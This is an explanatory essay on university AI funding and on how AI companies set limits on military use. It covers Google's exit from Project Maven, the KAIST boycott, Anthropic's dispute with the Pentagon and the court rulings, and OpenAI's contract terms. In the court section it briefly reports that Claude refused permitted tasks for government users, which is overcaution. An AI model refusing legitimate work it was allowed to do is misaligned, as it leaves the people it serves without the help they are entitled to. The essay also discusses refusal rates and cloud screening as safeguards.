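Some researchers lost their funding altogether. In March 2025 the Pentagon announced that it was ending its social science research, including studies under Minerva, one of the three programs Widder and colleagues had followed. Minerva's officials had wanted scholars to work on questions strategically important to national security, but doing so did not protect the scholars when new leaders decided those questions no longer mattered.

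### Other sources of money

NSF is the obvious alternative to defense money for a university researcher, because it does not ask whether a proposal would help the armed forces. For fiscal 2026, Congress rejected the administration's proposed cuts to research agencies and kept their funding stable overall, according to Harvard University's *Congress Moves to Finalize FY26 Appropriations* (2026).

At their current budgets, other federal agencies could not come close to supporting all the researchers who now rely on the Pentagon. The Pentagon supplied 46 percent of federal money for university computer science in fiscal 2022, and all other agencies supplied 54 percent. If every computer scientist with defense money applied to those agencies instead, the agencies would face about 85 percent more demand with the same budgets. Mathematicians who lost Army grants after the 1969 law met this problem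 on a small scale. One professor who refuses defense money adds very little to the competition for other grants, but a whole field could not switch to other agencies without new money from Congress.

NSF is also less separate from the military than its mission suggests. In 2019 it joined DARPA in a program on hardware and software that can learn from a continuous stream of new data. DARPA's call presented this as a way for machine learning systems to take in new data "in the field".

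Civilian grants may soon come with political conditions too. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule that would subject grants to more political review and make it easier to cancel projects that do not fit the president's priorities. Knott (2026), in *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*, reports that Congress delayed the rule until mid-December but that NSF had meanwhile proposed a similar one. More than 100 organizations protested to Congress that agencies were getting around the delay. Quinn (2026), in *Collins Supports Blocking OMB Grant Rule*, reports that Susan Collins, the head of the Senate Appropriations Committee, supports continuing to block the budget office's rule.

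Pentagon grants face this pressure too. In a 2026 call for proposals for laboratory equipment at historically Black and tribal colleges, officials cited a presidential order on grant oversight. A researcher who turns to NSF to avoid a sponsor's priorities might therefore encounter the president's there. Those priorities need not be military, which matters to someone who objects to weapons, but someone who mainly wants to be left alone would gain less.

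Companies have a great deal of money and influence in AI research. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia report that the largest technology firms contribute about a quarter of the papers at AI conferences. Researchers can't avoid the military simply by taking company money, however, because many companies have military ties. Garcia and Katirai listed 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They checked each sponsor's website, searched for other evidence and compared the names with six databases of arms and surveillance companies. Of the sponsors, 44 percent had documented ties to military or surveillance work. About 30 percent of those, or some 60 organizations, did not disclose the ties.

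The 44 percent includes conglomerates for which such work is a small part of the business, and only a few of the sponsors were openly military or surveillance companies. Some may also have started the work years after they sponsored a conference. Sponsorship also differs from a research grant because it buys a company a place to recruit students and show its products. It used to be cheap, with the top level at the European conference costing €10,000 in 2004 and £17,500 in 2020. Still, a student who turns down a defense fellowship and takes a company's job offer at such a conference may well end up closer to weapons work than the fellowship would have brought them.

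Foundations and government AI safety institutes suit safety researchers better, but they have offered far smaller sums. In 2023 NSF and the foundation Open Philanthropy announced a $20 million program on the safety of systems that learn. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute started a £15 million fund for AI alignment research, with companies among its partners. Each is worth little more than 1 percent of the $1.56 billion the Pentagon gave universities for basic research in fiscal 2022, although the Pentagon's money covered every field of science.

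These funders also steer research, since they exist to promote work on particular risks. They may even influence AI safety more than the Pentagon influences computer science, because AI safety is a smaller field and a researcher whom one funder turns down has fewer others to try. They do not need the results for a weapon, but a professor who disagrees with them about which dangers matter most could find them as hard to persuade as a DARPA program officer.

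A university that relies on Pentagon money would have trouble replacing it from any of these sources. Defense money made up 42 percent of Carnegie Mellon's research funding in 2023, and only two other American universities receive more of it. If the Pentagon cut its support there by a quarter, the university would lose about a tenth of its research money. Administrators in that position have a strong reason to accept a new audit or reporting rule, whatever individual professors think of it.

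Researchers at such a university can find military money hard to avoid. Sireesh Gururaja, who helped write the study of Pentagon solicitations, worked in Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science. In the study's acknowledgments, he said he appreciated the military funding that partly supported his work, though it had not paid for that study.

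## AI companies and their employees set limits on military work, since 2018

By 2018 the Pentagon was buying AI from technology companies as well as paying professors to study it. A company can refuse military work, as a professor can turn down a grant, but it can also sell the armed forces a product and forbid certain uses of it. Several AI companies have tried this, at first because their employees demanded it.

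### Google and Project Maven

By 2017, the Pentagon's drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In April of that year it set up Project Maven to get software that could pick out vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. Google supplied machine learning software and engineers as a subcontractor. Many Google employees learned of the work in March 2018, when the press reported it.

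About 4,000 Google employees eventually signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the contract and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. Managers replied that the software only flagged images for people to review, was for "non-offensive" uses, and relied on open-source code. The signers answered that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it for other purposes. They had a point, since software that identifies vehicles for analysts can also help pilots target them.

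Robert Work, who had started Maven as deputy secretary of defense, argued that the same software might save hundreds of soldiers or civilians. Lucy Suchman, who had criticized the Pentagon's AI plans in 1984, co-wrote a newspaper article supporting the employees. About a dozen of the employees resigned.

In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. The contract was reportedly worth $9 million, though leaked emails showed that managers hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. Google depended on machine learning engineers whom its competitors were eager to hire, so a protest by a few thousand employees could matter more to the company than a contract of that size.

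A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google would not build weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance tools that broke internationally accepted norms. It would still work with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. These rules might not have excluded Maven, because a company could say that the main purpose of its software was to analyze video. That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

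The employees' influence did not last. In December 2022 Google accepted a share of the contract that replaced the one it had declined. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

On February 4, 2025, Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that billions of people now used AI as a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should lead. They argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should therefore work together on AI that "supports national security". In place of the list, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human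 rights.

Even if democracies need strong armed forces, Google's new policy is harder to check than its old rule because it depends on judgment. Outsiders could have checked whether Google was building a weapon, but they cannot easily check whether its oversight is "appropriate". The old rule did not bind Google tightly either, since the company could delete it without asking anyone.

### The boycott of KAIST

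In spring 2018, during the Maven protest, AI researchers also tried to limit military work at KAIST, a leading South Korean science and technology university. KAIST had opened a research center on AI and defense that February with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales organized an open letter, and more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries signed it. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had been reluctant to take Pentagon money in the 1980s.

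The signers said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects until its president promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control". The president, Sung-Chul Shin, promised this almost immediately and said KAIST had never intended to build such weapons. The signers called off the boycott within days.

The boycotters' demands were limited, and KAIST met all of them. It kept the center, its partner, and the research topics it had announced, which included systems to help commanders make decisions, navigation for large unmanned submarines, and software to recognize and track objects. Google's employees, by contrast, had opposed object recognition for the military even if a person made the final decision. Still, the boycott showed that foreign colleagues can quickly get a public commitment from a university that values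 its reputation. Whether KAIST would have built autonomous weapons without the boycott is unknown.

### Contracts with four companies

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. All four make large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI had banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024.

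The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a lawsuit and described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The companies were to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, take part in simulated exercises, and help refine their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

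Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that these terms cast doubt on the companies' claims to have firm limits on autonomous weapons. The terms are weak evidence against those claims, because "autonomous systems" also covers unarmed vehicles and software that runs on its own. They are better evidence that the companies' engineers were helping the Pentagon decide how to use the product, beyond simply selling it.

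### Anthropic's two limits

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic later sued the government, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret clearance while these limits were in force.

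In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that a similar clause be added to every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its limits but kept two.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. He said Claude was not reliable enough to direct lethal weapons on its own, and a mistake could be very serious. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier if it wanted one.

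Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, argued in a memorandum that Anthropic wanted to constrain the armed forces beyond what the law requires and had asked for an "approval role" in operations. He also wrote that, during active operations, its leaders had questioned a use of Claude that their contract clearly permitted.

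The evidence for the last two points is thin. Michael later said that Anthropic had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic was apparently offering some flexibility, but a general who has to call a company during an operation could reasonably see this as worse than a fixed rule. The complaint about active operations came from a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to another contractor. Nobody has established what the executive was worried about, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

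Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Claude as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

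President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology on the afternoon of the deadline. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next day Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the courts decided

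Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts, and they disagreed.

In San Francisco, Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's computers, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that the company had a secret way in. Lin struck down the first designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

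The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case under the second law. In April it refused to suspend that designation during the case because it was unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. On September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority accepted that Hegseth had acted over a contract term he considered essential, not over Anthropic's opinions (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk at all.

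Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "restriction". Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was a contract term, which cannot shut down a model. But the company also trains Claude to decline some requests, and the majority noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks for government users. The best-documented case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Any language model may refuse unexpectedly, even if its maker has accepted every lawful use, so Katsas's worry applies to Anthropic's competitors too. The majority's stronger argument is that weighing such risks in wartime is the job of the president and the secretary, and judges have traditionally given them broad discretion.

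On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would rehear the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon and its contractors may not use Claude in the department's systems, but contractors can use it for other work. Lin's ruling stops most of the other agencies it covered from enforcing the president's ban.

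Most of the outside parties that filed briefs in the Washington case supported Anthropic. These supporters included retired senior officers, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, and a group of employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, who filed in their personal capacities.

### OpenAI's agreement

On February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI signed an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are also Anthropic's limits, but the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI and blacklisted Anthropic.

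The published terms suggest an answer.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most military uses allowed | "All lawful purposes" allowed |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Models may not direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
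| Company's means of checking | Cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model | Runs its own safety software in the cloud, with cleared staff involved |

Anthropic's limit on weapons applies regardless of the law, while OpenAI's depends on rules that the Pentagon partly writes. The Pentagon's current directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. But in the wording OpenAI published, only the directive is cited with a date, and only in a sentence about testing.

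OpenAI has the better argument on enforcement. It pointed out that other companies had relaxed their technical safeguards for military customers and relied mainly on usage policies, and Lin's ruling confirms that Anthropic could not enforce its policy by technical means. OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud, where it can update the software that screens requests, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This makes some misuse harder, but a model in the cloud could still help choose targets for weapons that other software guides. In an internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

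The surveillance clause in the table was added later. OpenAI's first version barred only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, and critics said this left too much room. Sam Altman, its chief executive, went back to the Pentagon, and on March 2 OpenAI published stricter wording that also covers data bought from commercial brokers. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that neither side had yet formally signed the new language. The dispute and the public reaction to it seem to have won a protection in OpenAI's contract that Anthropic had failed to get in its own.

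### A model with "minimal refusal rates"

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, September 2026) described a version of OpenAI's contract that the government had released under freedom of information law. That version required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both parties signed on February 6, recorded that OpenAI agreed to a contract version with the same number.

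OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the Pentagon agreed to remove the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and some days later said it was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts and found no draft marking on any page, but it had not received the version the government calls correct.

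Nobody disputes that the Pentagon asked for such a model, since OpenAI attributes the wording to the department. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted that wording. The agreement of February 27 has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out all of the section's text.

The request could have a legitimate purpose, since a model that refuses to discuss explosives is little use to a bomb disposal team. Anthropic also gave government users a version with fewer restrictions. But a low refusal rate removes a safeguard that works even when nobody is enforcing the contract. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, took the phrase to mean a model with little or no protection. She also objected to companies having the power to set limits on warfare, which she considered the duty of states. Hegseth had made much the same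 complaint about Anthropic, although he wanted less restraint on the military and Khlaaf wanted more.

### Maven after Google

Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company that has always welcomed military work, became its best-known contractor and built the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one screen. In 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract for the system worth up to $480 million, more than fifty times the reported value of Google's contract. The Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion the next year. Google's withdrawal may have slowed the project at first, but there is no public evidence of how much.

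The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after the president's order against Anthropic. American forces used the Maven Smart System for targeting, as the journalist Jack Poulson reported. Newsweek reported in November that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Claude had been part of the system, sorting and analyzing information. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that the military was still using Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". According to Fox News, US commanders confirmed that they used "advanced AI tools" and said that people made the final decisions.

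If those reports are right, the use broke neither of Anthropic's limits. It was not surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic does not count a strike that an officer approves as autonomous warfare. These limits are much narrower than what Google's employees wanted in 2018, when they objected to software that only labeled video. The limit on autonomous warfare also depends heavily on the officer's approval, and someone who must approve hundreds of targets in a day may have little time to question any of them.

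A strike on the first day of the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Journalists citing US officials attributed it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said he did not know whether Claude had played any part. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests to its model, so it could not have found out without the Pentagon's help, and it could not have detected a breach of its two limits either.

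### How easily the Pentagon found replacements

Anthropic's refusal, like the SDI pledge of the 1980s, did not stop the Pentagon from finding others to do the work. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline, and Google and xAI soon agreed to put their models on classified networks too. Google had left Maven eight years earlier because its employees objected.

The Pentagon took longer to change suppliers than to sign contracts. Hegseth had allowed six months for the transition, but in September the Pentagon still expected to need until October to move its classified AI work off Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC, reported that the Pentagon stopped using Claude in early October, about two months later than planned because so many systems depended on it.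 The government was also reluctant to do without Anthropic entirely. In April, while the Pentagon's blacklisting stood, the company was discussing its new Mythos model with the White House, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using the model for cybersecurity.

Refusing was far more expensive for Anthropic than it had been for Google, which gave up a contract worth a few million dollars. Anthropic told the court that the government's actions, if they took full effect, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of that loss would have come from Hegseth's attempt to cut it off from other customers, not from losing the Pentagon's business. Lin's ruling removed that part of the penalty. Until the rehearing request is settled, another AI company that wants to keep a limit on military use can expect to lose its Pentagon contracts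 and may also face a designation.
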